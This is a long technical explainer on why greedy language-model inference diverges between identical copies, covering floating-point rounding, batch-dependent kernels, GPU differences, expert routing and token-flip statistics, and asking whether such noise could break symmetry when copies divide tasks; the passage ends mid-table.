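# Floating-point and batching noise in language-model inference as a way for identical copies to diverge

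## Why identical copies need something to tell them apart

A large language model writes text by scoring every possible next fragment and then picking one. Even when the software always picks the fragment with the highest score, two copies of the model that start from the same prompt often write different answers. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on how a server groups and splits its work. The resulting small differences in the scores, called numerical noise, are occasionally enough to change a word. Most engineers regard the noise as a defect because it makes results hard to reproduce, but it might be useful in one situation, when identical copies must do different things and nothing else distinguishes them.

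Copies are identical here if they are instances of one model with the same weights, prompt and settings, and no name or role tells them apart.

### Two copies and eight tasks

Suppose two such copies receive the same list of eight tasks. They cannot exchange messages, and they must choose different tasks at the same moment. If both choose the first task, the step is wasted and they have to try again.

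Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Theory of Scene*. In its tabletop version, two agents must collect all eight balls within ten steps. If both select the same ball in a step, neither gets it. When both agents ran the same model on identical prompts at temperature 0, which always picks the highest-scoring token, no pair succeeded. The copies chose the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

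A short proof shows why identical copies need something to tell them apart. Let $s_t$ be a copy's state, meaning everything it has read and written up to step $t$, and let $x_t$ be the input it receives at that step. The copy takes action $a_t = f(s_t, x_t)$ and moves to state $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x_t)$. Both copies run the same $f$ and $g$.

1. The copies start in the same state, because they have the same weights, settings and history.
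2. They receive the same input, the list of eight tasks.
3. The rule $f$ is deterministic, so equal states and equal inputs give equal actions. Both copies choose the same task.
4. The rule $g$ is deterministic too, so both copies end the step in the same state.
5. The environment answers two equal actions with the same message, such as "nobody got this one". The next inputs are therefore equal, and steps 3 and 4 apply again.

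By induction, the copies never separate. This lockstep argument holds however sophisticated $f$ is. If a copy predicts its twin's choice and picks something else, the twin does the same and picks the same alternative. Telling the copies exactly how many of them there are does not help either. The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove the result for a ring of processors that act in rounds, even when each processor is given the size of the ring.

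The argument goes back to Dana Angluin, who showed in 1980 that no single deterministic program lets identical processors in an arbitrary ring choose a leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her example of a ring of four, in which opposite processors are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, the other does too.

### Private coins and shared coins

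Symmetry breaking is any process by which identical copies come to act differently. In the simplest kind, each copy flips its own coin and takes the first task on heads and the second on tails. The action now depends on the coin as well as on the state and the input, so the proof no longer holds. Two copies choose different tasks on the first flip with probability 1/2, and the probability that their first $k$ flips all match is $2^{-k}$.

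With eight tasks, a copy can do better by drawing one at random. If both copies draw independently from the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_8$, they choose the same task with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. This collision probability is 1 if a copy always takes its favourite task, and it is smallest, at 1/8, when every task is equally likely. So the copies take different tasks in a single step with probability at most 7/8. Yuan and colleagues prove this bound for any model, any shared prompt and any temperature. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) show that a player who chooses uniformly among $n$ options avoids the other player with probability $(n-1)/n$ whatever the other does, which is also 7/8 for eight tasks, and that no strategy guarantees more.

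Even with perfect coins to flip, the two copies do worse than they would with an agreed division of the work. To clear eight tasks in four steps, they must pick different tasks at every step, with eight, six, four and then two tasks left. Their best chance of doing so is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. Coin flips can still break the tie if the copies have time for a few more attempts.

A coin flip that both copies read cannot tell them apart, because its result is one more input that is equal for both, and the lockstep argument still applies. Randomness is private when each copy draws its values independently of the others, and shared when every copy gets the same values. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) works out when parties can elect a leader in the cases in between, where some share a source of random bits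 and others do not. If the parties can only post on a common board, they can eventually elect a leader exactly when at least one of them has a source to itself, because parties that share a source remain in the same state and none of them can stand out. If they instead send messages over private channels, which each party numbers for itself, they can count on eventually electing a leader exactly when the sizes of the groups that share a source have no common divisor larger than 1. For example, a group of two and a group of three can elect a leader, although no party has a source to itself. Copies that must divide a list of tasks without any messages each need their own source, because any two that share one will keep choosing the same task.

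### What would make noise as good as a coin

Identical processes can also be told apart without random bits. In *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, Blanchard and Guerraoui list the two sources of difference that computer scientists had relied on, an asymmetric network and independent random bits. They add a weaker one, the order in which events happen, which can be enough if it treats the processes differently. For copies of a language model, an asymmetric network corresponds to a name, a role or a different prompt, which the definition of identical copies excludes. Numerical noise seems much more like an accident of scheduling than like random bits, because it comes from how a server happened to arrange its work and was not added to separate the copies.

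The theory of distributed computing treats coin flips and accidents of scheduling differently. Itai and Rodeh evaluate a program by averaging over the random numbers its processors draw, but they take the worst case over the order in which messages arrive. A designer can therefore rely on the coins being random but must assume the least helpful schedule. Whether numerical noise should be treated like a coin or like a schedule depends on whether it has four properties of a good private coin.

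1. It must vary the decision. Randomness that changes the wording of an answer and leaves the chosen task alone separates nothing. Ballestero and colleagues asked pairs of players to name, say, a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Human pairs still agreed 3.5 percent of the time. Pairs made of two independent runs of one language model agreed 27 percent of the time, so the independence of the runs carried over only partly to the answers.
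2. It must be independent between copies. This can fail without anyone noticing. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same "random" keys for secure login.
3. It must be present when the copies need it. Blanchard and Guerraoui define the divergence time of a schedule as roughly the point by which events have given every process a distinguishable history, and they prove that the processes cannot all settle on distinct identifiers before then. A difference that appears after both copies have named their task comes too late for that choice.
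4. It must not be under an outsider's control. Blanchard and Guerraoui model the scheduler as an adversary, and a program that works only on lucky schedules fails against it. The operator of a model server decides how to arrange the work in just this sense. Anyone who can send the server traffic has some influence as well.

### How a server runs a language model

To judge the noise by these properties one needs a rough picture of what happens between a prompt and an answer.

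A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate the next step with a customer-service agent and a toy vocabulary of four actions: look up the order, with a logit of 2.5; escalate the case, 1.35; ask for clarification, 1.0; and deny the request, −1.0. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

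$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the four actions get about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the favourite to 87 percent, and raising it to 2 lowers the favourite to 45 percent.

The software can then sample, drawing a token according to these probabilities with pseudo-random numbers that a sampling seed fixes in advance. Or it can decode greedily, taking the token with the highest logit every time. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, uses no random numbers. Programs handle this setting as a special case because the formula would divide by zero, and they usually break an exact tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. The software appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer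 is complete, so each chosen token becomes part of the input to all later choices.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the machinery that vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, uses to serve thousands of people at once. Each request passes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it processes only the newest token at each step. It can do so because the server stores the keys and values of the earlier tokens, which are intermediate results that the model's attention mechanism uses to relate a new token to the text before it. Without this store, the model would have to recompute the whole text for every new token.

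A graphics processor that handled one request at a time would sit mostly idle, so the server combines requests into a batch and processes them together in one step. Before each step, a scheduler selects which requests to include. After the step, it removes the finished ones, and new arrivals can join. Some requests in the batch may be in prefill while others are in decode. The server joins all their tokens into one long sequence and applies a mask so that each request attends only to its own tokens, which keeps the content of one user's prompt from leaking into another user's answer.

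The server may also split a long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps. It may keep the keys and values from the start of a prompt in a prefix cache and reuse them for a later request that begins the same way. vLLM enables this cache by default. Two identical copies can therefore process the same text through different computations. The first request may compute the prompt from scratch while the second, arriving a moment later, reuses the stored results, and the two may run in batches of different sizes from start to finish.

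### A deterministic rule with more than one result

None of this should affect the answer. Under greedy decoding, a copy's state is its text so far, and its rule is to compute the logits and choose the token with the highest one. More generally, Hydari and Iqbal state that the output is a deterministic function of its inputs once the weights, the text, the decoding method, any random state and the numerical environment are all fixed. This looks exactly like the rule $f$ of the lockstep argument, and much everyday practice assumes that it is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists evaluations, regression tests and the use of models as judges among the procedures that rely on this assumption.

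Served copies diverge anyway. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 that gave it as "New York City".

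Divergence on this scale is not typical. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one fixed prompt through a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in batches of different sizes. In a batch of eight, the answer diverged at token 58 from the one the model wrote when the prompt ran alone, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched to the end. When Verma later repeated the whole sweep five times, this model gave the same answer in every run. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, repeated greedy runs on unchanged software differed in only 0.86 percent of cases. Noise that changes the output so rarely would be an unreliable way for copies to diverge, though Verma's figures come from controlled runs and do not show what would happen on a busy public server.

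The server behaves deterministically in all of these cases. Thinking Machines point out that it would produce exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But a single user supplies only one of those requests. The rest come from other users, and they determine the batch size at each step, though neither copy can see them. The lockstep argument assumes that both copies receive equal inputs, and equal prompts do not guarantee that on a shared server. Yet the mask keeps other users' tokens out of a copy's calculation, and in exact arithmetic the batch size would not affect its logits.

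## How the order of addition changes a model's scores

A processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it rounds every result to the nearest value that fits. The sum of many numbers can therefore depend on the order in which the processor adds them. Batch size affects the logits because it changes that order.

### Rounding in FP32, FP16 and BF16

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that holds its digits. Because the fraction has a fixed length, the available numbers are close together near zero, and the gap between them doubles at every power of two.

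Three formats matter for language models. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number. FP16 and BF16 use 16, so they take half the memory, but they divide the bits differently. BF16 has the same long exponent as FP32, so it covers the same range of sizes, but this leaves fewer bits for the fraction than FP16 has.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
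| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |

Language models commonly run in BF16, the coarsest of the three. Between 256 and 512 it contains only the even numbers. If a processor adds 1 to 256 in BF16, the exact answer, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last fraction bit is 0, which is 256, so the 1 disappears. Adding another 1 has the same result. If the processor adds the two 1s first, nothing is lost:

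$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.$$

Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms makes no difference. Floating-point addition is not.

The order of addition can change a sum even when the numbers are small. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the BF16 spacing above 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added earlier, each small number rounds away separately and the total stays at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same bits for these numbers, but the last bits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depend on the order. Extra precision therefore makes the effect smaller and rarer but does not eliminate it.

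Real programs have some of this extra precision. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of keeping a kernel's running totals in FP32 even when the inputs are in a shorter format. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, typically handles 16-bit matrix multiplications this way. In FP32, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in either order.

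The kernel still has to round the finished total to BF16 before passing it on, which can bring the difference back. Suppose two orders of addition give FP32 totals of 256.99997 and 257.00003. These are only two FP32 steps apart, but they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one becomes 256 and the other 258. Most totals are not that close to a boundary, but a model computes so many sums for every token that some will be. By default, PyTorch also allows BF16 matrix multiplications to do part of the addition itself at reduced precision.

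### Do GPU threads add in random order?

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. According to the usual explanation of numerical noise, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the parts are added in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues give this explanation when they write a sum with its terms in an order determined by thread scheduling.

A kernel's order of addition can vary between runs if it uses atomic additions, which let threads update a shared total without overwriting one another but do not fix their order. One of NVIDIA's summation routines has a mode that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs in that mode give slightly different totals. In the routine's default mode, the threads combine their partial sums in a fixed tree, so the same GPU returns the same bits every time.

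The cause of the noise affects how independent it is between identical copies. If thread timing were the cause, each copy would add numbers in a new order at every step, even on a machine with no other users, and its noise would be fairly close to independent of the other copies' noise.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines showed in September 2025 that this account is at best incomplete. They multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. The results were identical in every bit, although the GPU was rounding and running many threads in parallel. They explain that this is because the forward pass, the computation that leads from a text to its logits, usually contains no atomic addition.

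Other engineers largely agree. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) state in *LLM-42* that the kernels in a forward pass do not use atomic additions for their sums, while Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) say in *God Does Not Play Dice* that such additions are uncommon there. In *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for its library of matrix operations, NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run as long as the library version, the GPU architecture and the number of processing units on the GPU stay the same. The guarantee does not hold when a program runs several streams of work on one GPU at once, because the library may then select different implementations. It also does not cover the faster option in a few routines, which uses atomic additions. So the correction describes how people normally build and run these systems, but an unusual set-up could still produce noise from thread timing.

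Thinking Machines condense the situation into four statements that appear to conflict and are all true.

1. Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic. Kernels that rely on atomic additions can return different bits each time.
2. All the kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic. Given the same arrays of numbers, they return the same bits.
3. The forward pass of a whole server, such as one running vLLM, is deterministic as well, because it is a chain of deterministic kernels.
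4. For anybody who uses the server, the results are nondeterministic, because the rest of the batch changes from run to run.

A small change to the lockstep argument accounts for this. A copy's action is $a_t = f(s_t, x_t, e_t)$, where $e_t$ stands for how the server arranged the computation at step $t$. The rule $f$ is still deterministic, so copies stay in lockstep while their $e_t$ are equal, but they may diverge when their $e_t$ differ.

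### From server load to the last bits

The path from other people's traffic to a copy's logits has four links.

The batch size varies with the load on the server. Thinking Machines identify this varying load as the main reason almost all public model servers are nondeterministic. They add that servers running on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem as those running on GPUs.

The batch size determines the tiling, which is how a kernel splits its input into pieces for the GPU's processing units to work on in parallel. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processing units. A batch of one has a single row, $a, b, c, d$, so the kernel splits the row to keep both units busy. One unit computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the kernel then adds the two sums. A batch of four has enough rows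 to keep both units busy without splitting any, so each unit adds complete rows from left to right.

The tiling sets the reduction order, the order in which a kernel adds numbers. The kernel sums the same row as $(a+b)+(c+d)$ in the batch of one and as $((a+b)+c)+d$ in the batch of four.

The order of addition determines the last bits of the sum. Suppose the row is 200, 56, 1 and 1, and the units round to BF16 after every addition. In the batch of one, the partial sums are 256 and 2, which add to 258. In the batch of four, the running total reaches 256, and rounding then discards each 1, so the total stays at 256. The values in the other three rows do not enter this sum, but their presence changes how the kernel computes it, so the attention mask does not protect a copy from the effects of other users' traffic.

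A kernel without this dependence is batch-invariant. In Zhao and colleagues' definition, $F_n$ is the kernel applied to a batch $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $n$ requests, and $F_n(X)_i$ is its result for the request in slot $i$. The kernel is batch-invariant if

$$x_i = x'_j \;\Longrightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j \quad \text{for all } n, m, i, j,$$

where $X'$ is any other batch, of any size $m$. In words, equal requests get bitwise equal results however large the batch is, whatever else is in it and wherever in it they sit. A kernel that always cut the four-number row in the middle would qualify, but it would do needless extra work in large batches. The standard kernels for matrix multiplication, averages, softmax and normalization (a step that rescales the numbers between layers) do not qualify, though they do satisfy a weaker condition called position invariance, which applies to batches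 of a fixed shape.

### Split-K and Split-KV

Two operations account for much of this behaviour in real models. In a matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of $K$ products, where $K$ is often in the thousands. A kernel can give the whole sum to one group of threads, or it can use Split-K, which divides the $K$ products among several groups and then adds their partial sums. NVIDIA explains that its library may split when $K$ is large compared with the two dimensions of the output, one of which is the number of tokens in the batch. During decode each request contributes one token, so a server with few requests has a small output, which favours splitting. As more requests arrive, the output grows and splitting helps less. As Gond and colleagues point out, both the decision to split and the number of parts depend on the shapes of the matrices, so the grouping of a copy's sums may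 change when traffic increases.

Engineers' descriptions of Split-K seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues list it as a source of nondeterminism because the order in which the partial sums are combined depends on thread scheduling. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also describe the classic version as a race between atomic additions. Yet NVIDIA states that cuBLAS adds the parts deterministically. These accounts are consistent if they refer to different implementations. With ordinary use of cuBLAS, a server gets identical bits when it repeats a calculation with the same shapes, whereas with the atomic version its rounding noise would vary between runs. Cooper and colleagues note that single-device determinism is typically guaranteed, so the atomic version is probably the exception in today's servers.

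Split-KV applies the same idea to attention. When the batch has too little work to run in parallel, the kernel splits the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens into chunks, processes the chunks in parallel and merges the results.

Bao and colleagues print the code of one such kernel. It calculates the number of stretches by dividing a target of 528 by eight times the batch size and rounding up, with a maximum of 64. A request on its own gets 64 stretches, a request in a batch of eight gets 9, and one in a batch of 32 gets 3. Requests in batches of 66 or more are not split. These figures hold when the texts in the batch fill at least 32 pages of memory on average. If the average is between 4 and 31 pages, the target falls to 264, and a request in a batch of eight gets 5 stretches. A copy's reduction order thus depends on both the number and length of other users' conversations.

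The kernel comes from a collection that AI agents wrote. Bao and colleagues examined 131 of these programs, found 83 for which batch size is meaningful, and confirmed that 19 of those were not batch-invariant. Most passed, so dependence on the batch is common but not inevitable. Results from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own matrix library, do seem to usually depend on the batch. Cooper and colleagues compared the first row of a cuBLAS matrix multiplication at different batch sizes with the same row computed alone. On A100 and H100 GPUs, the row's bits changed at every batch size they tested from two upwards, and on the L40S, at all but the smallest. They used FP32, so high precision did not prevent the change.

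A changed bit in one kernel's output becomes part of the next kernel's input, and the difference can grow as it passes through the layers. Cooper and colleagues traced one such difference between two GPU types, again in FP32. It was about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in the output of the first attention layer, and it ended up changing the gap between the two highest logits by $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$.

Many differences never reach the logits, because a later rounding step absorbs them. Cooper and colleagues ran the same problems repeatedly on one GPU in BF16, so that only the make-up of the batches varied. At 95 to 99 percent of token positions, the gap between the two highest logits was bitwise identical from run to run. This may understate the effect on a public server, where the batch size varies more than in a benchmark run that keeps the server supplied with work. Still, two identical copies will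 not necessarily produce different logits at any particular token.

### Splitting a model across several GPUs

Batch size does not explain every numerical difference. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, and operators often split smaller ones across several GPUs for speed. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of using several GPUs. Under data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and handles some of the requests, which affects a request's arithmetic only by changing its batch size. Under pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds different layers and passes its results to the next, which does not split any sum.

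Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices within each layer. Some of the matrices can be cut so that each GPU produces different outputs, and this does no harm either. But others have to be cut along the dimension over which the model sums. With $C$ GPUs, each computes a partial product from its slice $X_i$ of the input and its slice $W_i$ of the weights, and the GPUs then add these together:

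$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i.$$

The number of GPUs therefore determines how the terms of a sum are grouped. If one GPU adds the row 200, 56, 1, 1 from left to right in BF16, it gets 256. If two GPUs add half the row each, they get 256 and 2, and the total is 258. Batch-invariant kernels do not prevent this difference, because it comes from how the row is divided among GPUs. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model the same mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, the outputs differed across all four settings.

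A deployment normally uses a fixed number of GPUs, so this number can make two copies diverge only if they run on deployments with different settings. But how the GPUs exchange their partial sums can vary with the batch. Gond and colleagues classify the common ring method, in which partial sums travel from one GPU to the next in a circle, as not batch-invariant. Zhao and colleagues explain that a number's place in the shared array can determine the order in which the GPUs' contributions to it are added. Methods that use a fixed tree avoid this.

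### Different types of GPU

GPUs differ in their number of processing units and in which kernels run fastest on them, so the software selects different kernels on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on the same device changed the result for 1 of the 9, because some settings were almost equally fast and small timing errors decided between them. Two servers with the same hardware could therefore use different reduction orders if each runs its own search at startup.

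Scores can also differ because of the hardware. Most matrix multiplications run on tensor cores, specialized circuits whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document and has changed between generations. NVIDIA warns programmers that the same function with the same inputs may not return identical bits on a different GPU architecture or with a different number of threads.

Cooper and colleagues found that, in BF16, changing the GPU type shifted the gap between the two highest logits by a median of 0.063. A shift of that size changes the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities by about 6 percent. When the software computed everything in FP32, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, which is some 3,500 times smaller than in BF16. Even then, the gap was bitwise equal on the two GPUs at only 4 percent of token positions.

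Cooper and colleagues also found a source of divergence in the prompt itself. The standard prompt template of Llama-3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, runs that were supposed to be identical received different prompts, and this alone produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6 percent of problems. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect. Two copies that started on either side of midnight would not be identical in the sense used here, though an observer could easily attribute their divergence to rounding.

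The GPU type, like the number of GPUs, stays fixed if requests always go to the same kind of machine. An operator with a mixed fleet may send one copy to an A100 and an identical copy to an H100, so the hardware can vary between requests. The difference is repeatable for each machine, which makes it more like a hidden but fixed difference between the copies than random noise.

### Expert routing

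Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a layer has many smaller blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one large block. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process that token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can change which experts the router picks for a token. If two experts are almost tied for the last available slot, a change in the final bits of their scores can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, and the layer's output changes by far more than a rounding error. This can't happen in a dense model, because it uses all its weights for every token.

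Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the routers' selection of experts changes. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems on one software system, then ran the same texts through another that developers use for training. About 10 percent of the routers' selections differed between the two systems, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of token probabilities, was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When Ma and colleagues forced the second system to use the same experts as the first, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so most of the excess over the dense model came from routing.

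Those percentages do not apply to two copies on one server, because Ma and colleagues compared two separate programs with different kernels throughout, and two requests to the same server have much more in common. The router selects the same experts whenever its inputs are bitwise equal, so its choices vary from run to run only if batch size or some other source has already changed those inputs. When the inputs have changed, a mixture-of-experts model should be more sensitive to the difference than a dense one. This may partly explain why Qwen3-235B, the mixture-of-experts model in Thinking Machines' Feynman test, diverged so much more than Verma's dense Qwen3-8B, although the two tests also differed in their prompts and in how the batches varied.

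## How a last-digit difference becomes a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score. This is more likely when the top two scores are close.

### When noise changes a token

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two highest logits at one position, as one copy computes them. The gap between them, $m = z_1 - z_2$, is the margin. A second copy, whose server arranged the arithmetic differently, gets $z_1 + e_1$ and $z_2 + e_2$ for the same two tokens. It ranks the runner-up above the favourite exactly when

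$$e_2 - e_1 > m.$$

The resulting change in the chosen token is called a token flip. For a flip to happen, the noise has to shift the difference between the two logits in the runner-up's favour by more than the margin. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the difference can shift by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a position with a margin wider than $2\varepsilon$ cannot flip. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses this bound as a starting point for deciding which positions a server should recompute.

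A margin of $m$ also means that the favourite is $e^m$ times as likely as the runner-up. In the customer-service example, looking up the order leads escalation by 1.15, so it is about three times as likely, and noise of a few hundredths doesn't change which is the favourite. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near-tie. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", a model assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". The margin is only 0.002, so the same amount of noise could make "butter" the favourite.

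Yuan, Li and colleagues report a case in BF16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. These probabilities imply that the logit for "know" was 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run and very slightly lower in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit may have been enough to cause the change.

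Such close contests are a small share of all positions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, a November 2026 study, compares the choices that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, makes when it processes a text alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, the choice flipped at 62 of 32,640 positions, all with margins below 0.05. Only 4.3 percent of positions had margins that narrow, and 4.4 percent of those flipped. Nothing flipped when the model processed the same texts alone a second time. A separate comparison of number formats on one type of GPU produced 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

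The same study tested nine possible predictors of the size of the noise, including batch size, position in the text and the model's uncertainty. Only the number format made a large difference. Uncertainty mattered more in *Beyond Reproducibility*, where Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and recorded token probabilities instead of logits. They found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Softmax accounts for most of the difference between the two results, because the same noise in the logits changes the probabilities less when the model is confident. When only two tokens are likely, a small shift $d$ in the gap between their logits changes the likelier token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)d$, which is $0.25d$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01d$ at $p = 0.99$.

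Fu and colleagues also found variations of similar size in all four models. They infer that some models' texts change more often because those models are less confident or write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier.

A few flips are harder to explain as near-ties. Chu and colleagues compared the tokens that five models chose in batched runs with those they chose in a batch-invariant reference run. In four of the models, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three, and in 94 to 99 percent of flips it was in the top two. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was in the top two in only 70 percent of flips and outside the top 50 in about a tenth. Some of this model's flips occurred at margins of 8 or more, where the favourite is at least about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up. The small rounding differences in the other examples could not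 cause those flips. The model is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, so the rule that noise decides only near-ties may be less exact for such models.

### From one token to a whole text

Let $q_t$ be the probability that position $t$ flips, given that two copies have agreed on every token before it. They write the same $n$ tokens only if no position flips, so their texts diverge with probability

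$$P(\text{diverge}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - q_t).$$

Chu and colleagues measured flip rates of between 0.3 and 1.3 percent per token, counting only positions before the texts diverged. Suppose the rate is 0.5 percent at every position. A ten-token answer then diverges with probability $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or about 5 percent, and a 1,000-token answer with probability 99.3 percent. The chance that two copies agree to the end of a 5,000-token chain of reasoning is less than one in a billion.

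The fine-tuning study contains enough data to check the formula. Its baseline model answered 256 school mathematics questions in an average of 119 tokens each, and 197 tokens flipped, a rate of 0.65 percent per token. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54 percent of the answers will diverge, and 53.8 percent did.

A constant rate is only an average and can be far off for a particular prompt. At 0.5 percent per token, about 40 percent of texts would diverge within 102 tokens, but none of Thinking Machines' 1,000 answers about Feynman did. The rate $q_t$ is close to zero where one token is much more probable than the rest, and most of the risk of divergence is at a few positions.

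The last-digit difference is exactly zero when two copies' servers arrange the calculation in the same way, which probably explains why Verma saw so few differences between repeated runs on unchanged software. A different arrangement may not change the text either, since Verma's fixed prompt produced the same text in a mixed batch of 128 as it did alone. Measured flip rates therefore describe a particular pair of arrangements, and a copy on a public server has no information about which pair applies to it and the other copy.

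### Why one flip changes everything after it

Until the first flip, both copies have the same tokens in context, and their logits differ only because of rounding. The flip gives them different contexts, so from then on their logits would differ even in exact arithmetic.

Chu and colleagues compared the stored keys and values of earlier tokens with those of the reference run. Before the first flip, the difference stayed level from token to token in all five models. At the flip it jumped, by a factor of 41 for the keys and 44 for the values in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan, Li and colleagues describe small errors accumulating as a model writes until they cause a large difference, but these measurements do not support a gradual build-up.

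They then tested whether the flip alone caused the texts to diverge. At every flip, they restored the reference run's token and its keys and values, and changed nothing else. On four models, this kept every text identical to the reference. Llama-3.1-8B averaged one repair per text, and the reasoning model averaged 2.35. Long texts diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, where a token can flip.

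In the 1,000 answers about Feynman, the first fork, between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", separated 8 answers from the other 992. Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 came from the larger group, which must have split repeatedly in the remaining 897 tokens. A few near-ties in each text are enough for this, because seven two-way forks in a row can produce 128 versions. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, which confirms that the batch had caused the variety.

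### The same problems in twelve settings

Yuan, Li and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of how far the texts diverge. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve settings, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Each model answered every problem once in each setting. Two were reasoning models that could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two were ordinary chat models limited to 2,048.

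The table gives their results for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each percentage is the share of problems on which at least one of the twelve texts differed from the others. The last column is the standard deviation of the twelve texts' lengths, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Diverged in BF16 | Diverged in FP16 | Diverged in FP32 | Spread in length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
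| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% | 2,774 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 4,015 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 53 tokens |
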